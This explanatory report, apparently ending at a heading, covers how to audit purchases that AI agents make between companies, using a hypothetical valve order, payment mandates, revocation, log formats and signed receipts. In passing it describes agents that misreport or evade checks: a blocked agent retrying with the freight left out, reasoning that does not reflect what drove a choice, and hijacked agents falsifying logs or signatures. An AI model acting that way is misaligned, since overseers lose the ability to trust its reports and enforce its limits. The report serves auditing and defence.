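1. Verify the checkout mandate by the rules the merchant had to follow, including every limit in the open mandate.
2. Recompute the hash of the merchant's signed checkout.
3. Confirm that the checkout receipt refers to this checkout mandate.
4. Verify the payment mandate, using the hash from the checkout mandate.
5. Confirm that the payment receipt refers to this payment mandate.

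If every step succeeds, the documents can serve as evidence of what the user and each other party saw. They provide much more evidence than the word "accepted" in an A2A task. However, AP2 doesn't specify how long anyone must keep the documents, how to retrieve them or how to resolve a dispute. It also doesn't cover delegation from one shopping agent to another.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* allows the agent's provider to sign in place of the user. The signature then shows that the provider vouched for the user's approval, so an auditor would also want the provider's record of that approval. AP2 is written for users who buy from merchants, and the fields it defines for closed mandates do not include the buyer's company or the signer's position there. A manufacturer would have to establish separately that its purchasing manager may commit it to spending €50,000.

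AP2 covers only authorisation and payment. A separate commerce protocol handles catalogues and changes to the order. In *Get In, Decide, Prove*, de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) name two protocols that standardise checkout between agents and businesses, the Agentic Commerce Protocol and the Universal Commerce Protocol. They caution that a signature is strong evidence for the facts it covers but does not show that the signed order matched what the person asked for.

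The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) extends AP2 by requiring the checkout mandate to contain the seller's complete checkout, including the seller's signature. The buying side's signature therefore also covers the seller's, so neither company can later swap in a different version of the offer without invalidating one of the two signatures.

### A €50,000 mandate for the valves

Suppose the purchasing manager had signed open mandates to buy 1,000 valves from this supplier for up to €50,000. The supplier would have signed Offer A and Offer B as separate checkouts. To accept one, the buyer's agent would have had to sign a closed mandate containing that checkout's hash, so it would be clear which offer the agent meant.

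Whether the mandate would also have kept the agent within its limit depends on which figure the software checks.

| Figure checked against €50,000 | Offer A | Offer B |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the valves alone | €48,000, passes | €47,000, passes |
| Total including freight | €48,000, passes | €51,000, fails |

AP2 does not guarantee that the second row applies, because it does not prescribe what a signed checkout contains. The example in the AP2 documentation, for a $199 pair of trainers, gives a total price and the words "Standard Shipping" but does not list the cost of shipping. UCP is stricter, since according to AP2 a UCP checkout includes a breakdown of the total price with tax and shipping. If the supplier had signed a checkout for €47,000 and left freight to a separate tariff, every signature would be valid, the mandate check would pass, and the supplier could still send a bill for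 €51,000. The buyer therefore needs both a limit and a rule that rejects any checkout with a cost still open.

AP2's limits for checkout mandates cover merchants and items but not prices. The €50,000 limit would therefore go into the payment mandate, which the supplier does not have to verify. This helps the buyer because the supplier need not learn how much the agent may spend, although it might if it is also its own payment processor. When the agent acts alone, it takes the payment mandate to the credential provider before it sends the checkout mandate to the supplier, so Offer B would fail before the supplier received an acceptance.

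Companies often order first and pay an invoice weeks later. If the two companies did not set up payment with the order, no credential provider would be involved when the agent accepted, and nobody outside the buyer would check the amount. The buyer would need its own checkpoint to check the amount before the agent accepted, with the power to withhold the agent's signature.

Even a correct limit on one order does not stop an agent from placing a second. AP2 forbids an agent from presenting another open mandate until it has received a rejection of the previous one, but this rule relies on the agent to comply, and AP2 otherwise does not trust the agent. AP2 also lets the user set a total budget for repeated payments, which requires somebody on the payment side to keep track of earlier payments. For a company that buys parts every week, the budget is probably the more useful control.

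### How often do sellers state the full price?

A limit on the total is useful only if the seller states a total. *Get In, Decide, Prove* provides the first substantial evidence on this, although it covers consumer websites, not suppliers of industrial parts. In the study, de Valois-Franklin and colleagues, who all work for Evolutionairy AI, a company in this field, used a fixed purchase instruction for each seller. They asked whether an agent could reach the offer, whether the published terms were enough to determine if the offer met the instruction, and what would later prove the terms.

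An in-depth examination of four large consumer brands in September 2026 found that three refused visitors that identified themselves as automated, though the same pages were readable in an ordinary browser with a person present. None of the four published enough to confirm that the purchase met the instruction given to the agent, because each left either the total or the refund terms unclear. A resort, for example, listed a nightly rate that included a mandatory charge but did not mention tax. No seller signed an offer, so before purchase the agent's own record was the only evidence of the terms.

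The researchers then tested access to 555 sites. At 105 of them (18.9%), neither of the two declared programs could read the home page. This share ranged from 8% of sports and venue sites to 43% of the 35 travel sites. The researchers sent no undeclared requests for comparison, so the figures do not show that the sites blocked the programs for identifying themselves.

The finding most relevant to the valve purchase comes from 330 online shops, which the researchers scored in October with fixed rules. Using the simpler of the two programs, they could determine the full price at 18 shops. They could not determine it at 178 shops, 137 because of tax and 41 because of shipping. The remaining 134 stayed undecided, often because the program could not read the page.

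The figure of 18 is probably too low. When an AI model audited 192 of the verdicts on prices and other terms, it agreed with 85% of the passes but only 57% of the failures, and the rules tended to miss terms that a page did state. No person has reviewed the disagreements. An AI assistant also judged the four detailed cases, which it had helped to design. The researchers describe the work as a pilot that does not yet validate the measurements. Still, correcting the errors found in the audit would raise the average score for terms by only one to three points among the shops with enough evidence to rank.

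Unclear freight costs are evidently a common problem, though a supplier's quotation to a business customer may well be more precise than a public shop page. An agent with a firm budget has to treat a missing cost as a reason to stop.

### When an agent has to ask for more authority

Sometimes stopping is the wrong outcome. Offer B might include faster delivery, and the manager might be happy to pay €51,000 for it. In such cases, the supplier's agent could use A2A's "authorisation required" state to pause the task and ask a person at the buyer for approval. If the buyer's agent is itself working for a coordinating agent, it can put its own task into the same state, and the agents pass the request up the chain until it reaches somebody who can decide.

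The current draft of the A2A specification, which AGNTCY quotes, does not define what the permission covers once that person agrees, what form it takes, how long it lasts or how anyone revokes it. An agent must not treat the change of state itself as permission. It also must not assume that a permission obtained this way covers later messages in the same task, unless the companies or the issuer have defined it so. If the manager approves €51,000 and the supplier then raises the freight by €500, A2A does not define whether the approval still holds.

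The supplier faces a related difficulty. A2A messages have no field that names the operation the sender wants, so a checkpoint must interpret the text to distinguish a request for a price from an order. AGNTCY proposes an extension in which the sender declares the operation, and a declaration could only reduce what the sender may do. It also proposes a standard permission tied to a single task. Neither exists yet, and AGNTCY has an interest in both because it builds the identity layer they would depend on. However, anyone can check its account of the gap against the A2A specification.

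### Why a withdrawal can arrive too late

A company can also take authority back, for instance when a manager notices that an agent is negotiating on outdated figures. The order to revoke has to reach every system that might still accept the agent's authority. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide the process into six stages:

1. The issuer records the revocation.
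2. The issuer's system queues a signed notice.
3. The receiving system acknowledges the notice.
4. The receiving system verifies and stores it.
5. Every gateway, meaning every checkpoint that admits or blocks the agent's actions, begins to refuse them.
6. No further action takes effect during a set period of observation.

The acknowledgement does not prove that the revocation has taken effect at every gateway. Liu and colleagues tested this on 16 machines with two receiving systems, each responsible for four gateways. Both systems acknowledged and stored the revocation, but the researchers blocked the connection between one of them and its gateways. Of 225 actions attempted after the revocation, 112 went through and changed files or database records. All 30 rounds gave the same result, and so did a second installation. The researchers had assigned exactly 112 actions to the cut-off gateways,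 so the share does not estimate how often revocation fails in practice.

Liu and colleagues also ran a live agent that chose its own next steps. When the revocation reached the gateways, the gateways refused all 31 later calls. When it reached only the receiving system, 344 later calls went through and 145 of them changed something. The two cases looked identical to the issuer up to the fourth stage, and they prove that no monitor limited to those four stages can reliably tell them apart.

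In the valve purchase, the manager might revoke the mandate at 10:00 and receive the supplier's acknowledgement a second later, while the supplier's ordering system still treats the mandate as valid and accepts the order at 10:05. The buyer's log would show a revocation before the acceptance, and the supplier's log would show a valid mandate when it accepted the order. Both logs would be accurate, so an auditor would also need to know when the supplier's checkpoint began to refuse the agent. The buyer cannot record that time, and the supplier may not think to.

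Short-lived mandates reduce the risk, because a mandate that expires at 10:02 cannot authorise an order at 10:05, even if no one has revoked it. AP2 recommends the shortest period in which the agent can finish its task. This suits a purchase that takes minutes. A negotiation over several days would need either repeated renewals, each with its own approval, or a longer mandate and an agreement between the two companies on whose clock determines when a revocation takes effect.

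## What must a log contain for an auditor to reach a verdict?

The supplier doesn't need to know the buyer's spending limit, so an auditor checking whether the buyer's agent kept to it has to start with the buyer's log. In the valve purchase, that log contains only the line "offer accepted, within limit".

Nian and colleagues derive what a log must contain from the verdict an auditor should be able to give. A verdict covers the action, the context in which the agent took it, whether it complied with a stated rule, who was responsible, and what protects the record from later changes. Each part depends on a different condition, and if any condition fails, the verdict is incomplete or untrustworthy.

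| Condition | The auditor's question | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions that appear in the log; share of the necessary fields that the log preserves for those actions |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of the run's phases that the log shows; number of steps, or amount of time, in the missing phases |
| Policy checkability | Can an auditor decide whether the action complied? | Share of rules an auditor can decide from the log; delay between a violation and the time when the log reveals it |
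| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain back to whoever started them; average length of the recovered chain |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Level of protection, from 0 to 3; time it takes to verify the record |

### The conditions applied to the valves

Relevant actions are those that matter to some rule, such as tool calls, approvals and delegations. Suppose the buyer's agent took four: it checked the stock, requested a price, accepted an offer and entered the order. The log records only the acceptance, so it covers 25% of them. An auditor might need five fields to reconstruct the acceptance: the type of action, the offer, the quantity, the total and the currency. The log contains only the type, or 20% of the fields. The second figure is an average over the actions that the log covers, so a company could raise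 it by deleting the least complete entries. That would lower the first figure, which is why Nian and colleagues use both.

Lifecycle coverage is about which phases of a run the log records, including blocked attempts, retries and handovers. For example, the agent might have tried to accept Offer B, been blocked by a checkpoint that refused €51,000, and tried again with the freight left out. If the log recorded only the successful attempt, the purchase would look ordinary. Nian and colleagues also measure how much is missing, because a log that omits one phase in ten could be missing a single step or a thousand.

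For attribution, the chain runs from whatever carried out the action back to whoever started it. In the valve purchase, it could run from the ordering system to the negotiating agent, then to a coordinating agent and the purchasing manager. If the log listed only the ordering system and the negotiating agent, the auditor would recover a chain of length two, and the action would not count as attributed.

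At level 0 of the integrity scale, people can change entries without detection. At level 1 nobody can delete or reorder entries, and at level 2 hashes link them. At level 3 entries carry digital signatures, so an outsider can verify them without relying on the company's own system.

Nian and colleagues call a run auditable if it meets a threshold on each of seven of these measures. The deployer sets the thresholds, and the researchers offer no evidence on how high they should be. Percentages can also mislead for purchases, because a log with 99 of 100 relevant actions scores 99% even if the missing one is the acceptance. A buyer would probably do better to insist on every field for every commitment and tolerate gaps elsewhere.

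### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

The framework covers structural rules, such as "No commitment above €50,000 without approval", which software can check from recorded fields. It does not cover rules like "Get the best value", which take judgement to check. An auditor who applies a structural rule to a log can find that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that the log is not sufficient to decide.

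Nian and colleagues prove a short proposition about this last outcome. An auditor can decide a rule only if each field the rule requires appears in the log for at least one of the steps that could help decide it; otherwise, the rule is undecidable. The researchers concede that this is "not a deep result", but it means that a company cannot make up for a missing field by logging more events.

For the €50,000 rule, F contains the total of the accepted offer, its currency and the approval. The buyer's log has none of them, so an auditor cannot tell whether the rule was followed.

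If the buyer had also saved every message from the negotiation, the log would contain both Offer A (€48,000) and Offer B (€51,000), but it still wouldn't record which one the agent accepted. The agent complied if it accepted Offer A and violated the rule if it accepted Offer B without approval. Further messages about other matters, such as delivery dates, wouldn't help the auditor determine which happened.

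The missing field may appear in another step, since R covers every relevant step. If the buyer logged its agent's tool calls, an order entry of €48,000 would provide a total. But this would be the total the agent acted on, and the supplier might hold the buyer to a different one.

The proposition gives only a necessary condition, so a log with every required field can still lead to a wrong verdict. Offer B would still pass if its total field left out the freight.

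An empty approval field is also a problem, because it could mean that nobody approved the purchase or that nobody recorded the approval. Nian and colleagues find the same ambiguity with missing phases, and suggest that logs may need explicit markers for the start and end of each phase. For approvals, the field can contain "none" when nobody approved the purchase.

### An entry that would decide the rule

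The buyer's log could have contained an entry like this:

| Field | If the agent accepted Offer A | If the agent accepted Offer B |
|---|---|---|
| Time and action | 14:05:12 UTC, acceptance | 14:05:12 UTC, acceptance |
| Agent and version | Purchasing agent, 3.2 | Purchasing agent, 3.2 |
| Counterparty | The supplier's name and its agent's identifier | The supplier's name and its agent's identifier |
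| Offer identifier | A, with a hash of the offer | B, with a hash of the offer |
| Quantity | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Unit price | 48.00 | 47.00 |
| Freight per valve | 0.00 (included) | 4.00 |
| Total | 48,000.00 | 51,000.00 |
| Currency | EUR | EUR |
| Costs still open | None | None |
| Authority used | Mandate M-17, up to €50,000 including freight | Mandate M-17, up to €50,000 including freight |
| Approval | None | None |
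| Result of the check | Complies | Violates |

An auditor can recompute Offer B's total as 1,000 × (€47 + €4) and compare it with the mandate. The auditor needs every row except the last, which is the only one the buyer's actual log contained.

Ordinary code should copy the figures from the supplier's offer into the log, because the agent's summary of them may already contain a mistake. The code should also write the entry before the acceptance goes out. Had it done so here, it could have stopped Offer B, and the buyer would have had no dispute.

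The supplier's log needs a similar entry, showing which offer the supplier's agent took "accepted" to refer to and what evidence of authority it saw. The buyer can use its own entry to check whether its agent obeyed the €50,000 rule, but that entry can't settle what the buyer owes, because the supplier's log might contain an equally complete entry for the other offer.

### Evidence for the framework

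Nian and colleagues support their argument with three studies, all of which use tools they developed themselves.

To check whether existing agent software meets even basic requirements, Nian and colleagues scanned the code of six open-source projects, including the programming agents OpenHands and SWE-agent, without running it. The scan produced 617 security findings, 269 of them rated critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted unchecked input from the language model. The researchers reason that a system with such weaknesses is unlikely to produce trustworthy records.

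That is plausible, but the scan did not measure what the projects log. The count is also uncertain, since only 134 findings were in the tool's highest confidence tier. When the researchers ran a later version of the tool on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, it produced 680 findings, and automated sorting dismissed 615 of them as likely false alarms. None of the six projects is a purchasing system, and the researchers examined no commercial software, so the study provides little evidence of what records a manufacturer or its supplier would have.

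The second study, which is more directly useful, tested Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against the company's rules, and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person. Aegis wrote a signed record of each call with its full inputs, its output and the decision. It blocked all 48 attacks that the researchers had selected and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds, whereas a language model typically takes one to 30 seconds to respond.

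Speed is therefore a weak reason not to record actions. In a deal between two companies, though, Aegis would capture only the calls of the company that installed it. Its records identify the immediate executor but not the full chain of delegation. It also cannot check a total that is absent from the call. If the buyer's agent passed only the word "accepted" to its messaging tool, Aegis would record that word but have no total to compare with €50,000.

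The third study examined what an auditor can recover when the logs are gone. Each agent's model slightly adjusts its choice of words according to a secret key, and an auditor with the register of keys can later estimate which agent wrote each passage. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens (words or pieces of words) to the right agent. In a harder test, where the researchers removed all agent identifiers, agent-level attribution was only 22% to 24%, though other methods reached at most about 4%.

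This might help a company whose staff had pasted several agents' output into one report. It would help very little with the valve purchase, because nobody disputes who wrote "accepted". Both companies would also have had to build the signal into their agents and give the auditor their keys, and a one-word acceptance is too short to carry much of a signal.

Nian and colleagues have not yet done a complete audit of any system. They also list as an open problem how several parties who each hold part of the record could reach a joint verdict without any of them holding all of it.

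### The Agent Audit Trail draft

A shared log format would save companies from inventing their own fields. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes one through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. It is an individual draft, so it is not an IETF standard. Sharif, of the company CyberSecAI, published version 01 in August 2026, and it expires in February 2027 unless he renews it.

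Each record has 12 mandatory fields. Five identify the record, the session, the preceding record, the agent and the agent's version. The other seven give the time, the type of action, its details, the outcome, how thoroughly the agent's identity was verified, a hash of the preceding record, and whether the logging software wrote the record before, during or after the action.

Sharif added the last of these in version 01, because a record written after an action cannot show that a check took place before it. If a check refuses an action or refers it to a person, the software must record this before the action could have run. When an outside authority has certified the agent's identity, Sharif also recommends that a component independent of the agent write the records, since an agent that keeps its own log could leave things out.

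These rules would improve the buyer's log, but an auditor still could not tell from it whether the €50,000 rule was broken. The format has no field for an offer, and to protect privacy it requires hashes in place of raw inputs and outputs. The log would contain a hash of the word "accepted", which is the same for either offer. A company may keep the original data in a separate system, linked by the record's identifier, and the auditor would need access to that system as well.

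The closest field to a total is an optional "cost estimate" with an amount and a currency. In Sharif's worked example, it contains a payment of £500. But his definition also mentions computing costs and tokens, so another company might use the field for the cost of running the agent. Companies can add their own fields, such as an offer number and a total, to the details of an action. However, the draft forbids raw input, and it is unclear whether a price copied from the supplier's offer would count as raw input.

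*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), an IETF draft, defines a format for records of agents' conversations. It was published in February and was due to expire in August. Another IETF draft describes an architecture that aims to link a user's intent, the delegation, the authorisation and the action across records that different systems keep. This seems closer to what a deal between two companies needs, since neither company will have the whole chain in its own log.

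### OpenTelemetry's conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that gives software monitoring data a common format. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation such as a call to a model or a tool. The conventions for generative AI specify names for a span's attributes, including an agent's identifier and name. Honeycomb, a monitoring company, lists others for the conversation, the requested model and the tool.

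Engineers use this data mainly to find out why a system is slow, expensive or faulty. The conventions have grown quickly. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, additions in versions 1.37 to 1.41 include details of tool calls, attributes for MCP and a count of reasoning tokens. None of the changes it lists concerns prices, mandates or approvals.

The conventions are also still unstable. Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and that this repository had no official release as of 21 August. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* recommends that older monitoring software keep its existing attribute names by default. Two companies that both use OpenTelemetry could therefore log the same thing under different names.

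| What an auditor of the valve purchase needs | Agent Audit Trail, version 01 | OpenTelemetry's conventions |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Mandatory identifier and version | Identifier and name |
| The tool call | Tool name and hashes of inputs and outputs | Tool name and details of the call |
| The offer and its price | No dedicated field | No dedicated attribute |
| The total and currency | Optional cost estimate | No dedicated attribute |
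| The rule | Optional reference to the policy | No dedicated attribute |
| Human involvement | Records of referrals and overrides | No dedicated attribute |
| Protection against changes | Mandatory hash links, optional signatures | Outside the scope of the conventions |

A company can use either format as a base and add the commercial fields. Without those fields, it can easily repeat the buyer's mistake. In the example log entry in Microsoft's documentation on agent audits, the policy result is just "allowed". The format has room for extra data, but a developer who copies the example for the valve purchase will record "allowed" where the buyer's agent wrote "within limit".

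### Should the log include the model's reasoning?

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning before they act. The buyer's agent might have written, "Offer B has the lower price, 1,000 × €47 = €47,000, so within limit." An auditor reading this would see that the agent had probably left out the freight, and the company would know what to fix.

An agent's logged reasoning is weak evidence of why it made a choice. The model generates its reasoning as text, just as it generates its messages, and that text may not describe what determined the choice. The agent might have preferred Offer B because of a persuasive phrase in the supplier's message and then written a justification about price. An auditor can test the reasoning against other records. If the reasoning cites a price of €47,000 but the agent then entered €48,000 in the ordering system, the reasoning does not explain what the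 agent did.

The same caution applies to other fields that the agent fills in from its own assessment, such as the optional fields in Sharif's format for the agent's confidence and the number of alternatives it considered. The agent may report these numbers no more accurately than it reports its reasoning, even though they look more objective.

Reasoning is also sensitive. It is likely to include the buyer's limit and how much more the buyer might have paid, which the supplier could use in the next negotiation. It could also include personal data or confidential material from other documents the agent had read. Sharif's solution is to put only a hash of the reasoning in the log. If the company keeps the text elsewhere, it can later show that the text matches the hash. However, the company can also withhold reasoning that hurts its case by saying that it has deleted the text.

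Storing an agent's reasoning adds some cost. Sharif estimates that each record takes up at most 2,000 bytes, so an agent with 10,000 records a day needs at most about 7 gigabytes a year. A thousand words of reasoning take up roughly 6,000 bytes, so keeping that much for every record would at least quadruple the total. Most companies can afford that, and controlling access and handling deletion requests probably costs more than the disk space. Recording only the number of reasoning tokens, as OpenTelemetry's conventions now allow, avoids both costs but doesn't show why the agent chose an offer.

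The €50,000 rule does not require any of this, because it concerns what the agent committed the buyer to, not why. It would be sensible to log the offer, the total and the approval for every purchase, and to keep the reasoning in a restricted store until the buyer has checked and paid the invoice. The auditor could then use the reasoning as a lead when the other records show that something went wrong.

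## How can a record convince the party that did not write it?

Suppose the buyer had kept a complete log entry showing that its agent accepted Offer A for €48,000. The buyer's own auditor would be satisfied, but the supplier would have little reason to believe the entry. The buyer controls the log, so it could have written the entry after the invoice arrived, and it saves €3,000 if the entry names Offer A. If the supplier's log names Offer B, the buyer can raise the same objection.

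Both companies want non-repudiation, the property that a party cannot credibly deny having sent, received or done something. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) is mainly about scientific experiments, but it also defines the property for agents. The definition starts with a list of the kinds of action that an agent must account for, such as messages and tool calls. For every listed action, the record must tie together which agent acted, what the inputs and outputs were, and where the action came in the sequence. Nobody, including the company that runs the agent, can then deny or alter any of these details without a check failing. The definition also requires completeness, which means that no listed action may take effect before its entry exists.

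### A hash chain with three entries

A hash chain links each log entry to the one before it. If H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data, the first three hashes are:

- h₁ = H(entry 1)
- h₂ = H(entry 2 ‖ h₁)
- h₃ = H(entry 3 ‖ h₂)

The buyer's log of the valve purchase might look like this. The hashes are invented, and real ones are much longer.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
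|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:03:20, received Offers A and B | None | 3f9a |
| 2 | 14:05:12, accepted Offer B, total €51,000 | 3f9a | 7c1e |
| 3 | 14:05:15, entered an order for 1,000 valves | 7c1e | b205 |

When the invoice arrives, somebody at the buyer changes entry 2 to "accepted Offer A, total €48,000". The hash of entry 2 is now e48d, but entry 3 still contains the old hash, 7c1e. An auditor who recomputes the chain finds the mismatch and knows that somebody has changed the log, but cannot tell what entry 2 used to contain.

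This catches only a careless forger. The buyer can also put e48d into entry 3, which changes that entry's hash from b205 to 19f6, and every link matches again. A computer can repair a chain of a million entries in seconds. The auditor can detect the repair only by knowing that the last hash used to be b205, so somebody outside the buyer must have kept a copy of it, called a checkpoint. If the buyer's software had sent b205 to the supplier at 14:06, the buyer could no longer have changed any of the three entries unnoticed, and the supplier would not have needed to see them.

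Even with a checkpoint, the chain protects only what the software originally wrote. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an experiment from *Hearsay*, a preprint by Dai and colleagues, which tested the log that an agent's own software keeps by introducing 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, whereas a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

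### What the owner's signature adds

The buyer could also sign its log. It could still rewrite an entry, because it holds the key and can sign the new version. The signature becomes useful once another party has a copy of the signed entry. If the supplier's copy names Offer B and the buyer later produces a signed version that names Offer A, the supplier can show an auditor both.

Reid and colleagues recommend that each participant sign the record of what its own agents did. They note that the signature commits the participant to the record's accuracy but does not prove that the action happened. A company that has signed an account of a deal can no longer change it to suit its side of a dispute.

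The way a record is signed also affects who can rely on it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that authorises agents' actions and marks each message with a tag computed from a secret key. This is faster than a digital signature, but the user and the checking gateway hold the same key, so either could have made the tag. The gateway's operator can rely on the tag because they know the gateway did not make it, but an outside adjudicator who distrusts the operator cannot. If the buyer and supplier shared a key, each could claim that the other had forged the acceptance.

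A company also has to keep its signing key away from its agent, or a hijacked agent could sign anything. *InterSAGE* (2026) describes a protocol for agents of different owners in which a protected layer of software, called the kernel, holds the key and makes every signature. It concludes that a valid signature shows that the named agent performed the recorded action, unless somebody compromised the kernel. This exception is important in a dispute between companies because, if the buyer runs the kernel on its own computers, the supplier still has to trust the buyer's administrators.

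A signature also does not prove what a person meant. Surapani and colleagues distinguish key-holder non-repudiation, which proves that the holder of a key made a signature, from intent non-repudiation, which would prove that a human understood and intended the specific result. They consider the first reliably achievable but the second an open problem, because a language model turns the human's instruction into an action, and that step leaves no cryptographic record. A signed acceptance of Offer B would show that the buyer's key approved €51,000, but not that the purchasing manager wanted to pay for freight.

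### Signed receipts in electronic data interchange

A signature by the log's owner helps the other company only if it gets a copy. The buyer is in a stronger position if the supplier signs a statement of what it received, and companies have had a standard for this since long before language models. Electronic data interchange (EDI) is the exchange of orders, invoices and similar documents between companies' computers in fixed formats. AS2, which Moberg and Drummond (2005), in *MIME-Based Secure Peer-to-Peer Business Data Interchange Using HTTP, Applicability Statement 2 (AS2)*, define, sends such documents over the internet and can return a signed receipt. With all its protections switched on, an order goes like this:

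1. The buyer signs and encrypts the order and asks for a signed receipt. It keeps the order, the message's identifier and its hash.
2. The supplier's system decrypts the order and verifies the buyer's signature.
3. The supplier's system returns a signed receipt containing the identifier and the hash of what it received.
4. The buyer verifies the supplier's signature and compares the hash in the receipt with the one it kept.

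Moberg and Drummond say that non-repudiation of receipt occurs only after the last step. They call it a "legal event" rather than a technical message, because it comes from holding the relevant evidence. A buyer that keeps the receipt but deletes the order loses its proof, because the receipt contains only a hash, from which nobody can reconstruct the order.

AS2 lets companies choose among twelve combinations of encryption, signatures and receipts, and only the one that includes all three provides all the protections. The strength of the evidence also depends on the hash function. The 2005 standard recommends SHA-1 and allows MD5, but cryptographers have since constructed pairs of different documents with the same hash under each of them, so a receipt based on either could match two different orders. *AS2 Specification Modernization* (Petta, 2026), a draft replacement for the standard, keeps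 the same exchange of messages and receipts but requires support for the stronger SHA-256.

Most of this would work for agents. AS2 is not limited to EDI documents, so two companies could send their agents' offers through it, or add the same kind of receipt to A2A through an extension. Either approach would settle a dispute in which the supplier's copy of Offer B includes freight of €4 and the buyer's copy does not. The supplier would have signed the offer and the buyer would have signed a receipt containing its hash, so only one of the two copies would match the hash.

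A receipt would not settle the dispute over the valves, where nobody denies that the message said "accepted". It acknowledges that a message arrived intact, and the receiving system can return it without anybody deciding whether the terms are acceptable. Traditional EDI avoids many disputes of this kind because an order has fixed fields for the item, quantity and price. Companies that use AS2 also typically exchange addresses when they set up an agreement, but agents acting for strangers on the open internet would not have done this.

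### Logs that outsiders watch

A receipt shows that the supplier got a message, but the two companies might later disagree about when it was sent, or one might lose its copy. They could deposit their signed records with a third company, but they would have to trust it not to change or backdate them. A transparency log reduces the need for this trust because it is an append-only public record whose operator cannot alter or remove entries without detection.

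Most transparency logs use a Merkle tree, a structure that condenses any number of entries into a single hash. With four entries, the operator computes:

- h₁ to h₄, the hashes of the four entries
- h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂) and h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)
- the root, H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

Changing any entry changes the root. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the operator only has to provide h₄ and h₁₂. The buyer hashes its own copy of the entry to get h₃, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, and combines that with h₁₂. If the result equals the published root, the entry is in the tree. For a log of a million entries, such a proof requires about 20 hashes, so the buyer need not download the other entries.

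The operator could still cheat by showing the buyer one root and the supplier another. Independent organisations called witnesses guard against this. Each witness keeps a copy of the last root it saw, checks that the new tree only adds entries to the old one, and then signs the new root. A company that requires signatures from several witnesses can be confident that others see the same log, unless enough of the witnesses conspire with the operator. Web browsers rely on public logs of this kind to expose wrongly issued website certificates.

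A transparency log would remove the suspicion that the buyer wrote its entry after the invoice arrived. If the log's operator had added the signed entry, or just its hash, at 14:06, the other party would know that the buyer had written the entry by then. The log would not show whether the entry was true, because neither its operator nor its witnesses took part in the deal.

The IETF's working group on Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT) is standardising signed statements and the receipts that a transparency log issues for them. According to *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026), the group's drafts mainly cover software supply chains, and none applies these statements and receipts to agents' tool calls. *OpenA2A Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Fane, 2026), an individual draft, proposes a transparency log of agents' identities and credentials. An auditor could use it to check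 whether the supplier's agent had a valid credential on the day of the sale, but the log would not record the sale itself.

### Sello

Figuera, an independent researcher, combines signed receipts with a transparency log in a protocol called Sello. Sello leaves the record to the services that the agent contacts, rather than to the agent or whoever runs it. Figuera calls the agent's principal its owner, and distinguishes the owner from the operator, who runs the agent's infrastructure and may be a different company. In the valve purchase, the buyer is the owner and the supplier's system is the service:

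1. The buyer's agent receives an authorisation token. It contains the buyer's public encryption key and can also list the logs to use. The issuer signs the token, so neither the agent nor its operator can replace the buyer's key with another.
2. The agent presents the token when it asks the supplier for a price. The supplier's system verifies the token and answers or refuses the request.
3. The supplier's system writes a receipt with the type of action, a hash of the request, a hash of the response, the result and the time.
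4. It encrypts the receipt so that only the buyer can read it, signs the encrypted receipt with its own key, and publishes it in a transparency log. The log returns proof that it has added the entry.
5. The buyer computes the hash of the token and searches the log for receipts labelled with that hash. It checks that each one is in the log, verifies the supplier's signature, and decrypts the receipt.

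A hijacked agent can falsify its own log but not these receipts, because it does not have the supplier's key. Sello also limits the damage if somebody steals that key. Once the supplier reports the theft, the buyer rejects every receipt added to the log at or after the reported time. The buyer relies on the log's clock because a thief could write any time into the receipt.

The cryptography takes little computing time. On an ordinary laptop, creating a receipt took a median of about 0.45 milliseconds and verifying one about 0.28 milliseconds. An encrypted and signed receipt takes up 467 bytes, and Figuera estimates that an owner could check 100,000 of them in 32 seconds. These measurements used a simulated log on the same machine, so they exclude the delay of sending receipts to a real one. Figuera suggests that services answer the agent first and publish the receipt afterwards. This keeps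 the exchange fast, but a service could then answer and never publish the receipt.

The main limitation Figuera admits is missing receipts. An agent that acts without calling a participating service leaves no receipt, so an empty log doesn't show that the agent was inactive. Search results can also omit receipts. If a log holds 20 matching receipts and its operator returns only ten, those ten still pass every check. The owner could download the whole log, use several logs, or demand a signed statement that the results are complete, but the first version of Sello requires none of these. Its reference log, Rekor, may also need extra software to support searches by the token's hash.

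Sello also cannot detect a service that conspires with the agent's operator to sign false receipts. Figuera responds that real activity usually involves several services, so a fabricated action would lack receipts from some of them. But a purchase from one supplier may involve no other service that could provide a receipt.

Services also have no reason to take part yet, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. He suggests that laws could require receipts, payment systems could settle only with services that issue them, or customers could pay those services more. Trading partners may have an easier solution, since a large buyer can make receipts a condition of its contracts.

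However, Sello works less well for disputes between companies, a problem Figuera does not dwell on. He treats the service as an independent witness, like a notary, and this works when the buyer wants to check on its own agent. But when the buyer and supplier disagree, the witness is not independent, because the supplier runs the service. The supplier cannot disown its receipt, so the buyer can use it as good evidence against the supplier, but it does little to support the supplier's own case. The supplier also gets no receipt from the buyer unless the supplier's agent calls a service that the buyer runs.

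### A2A-ForensicTrace

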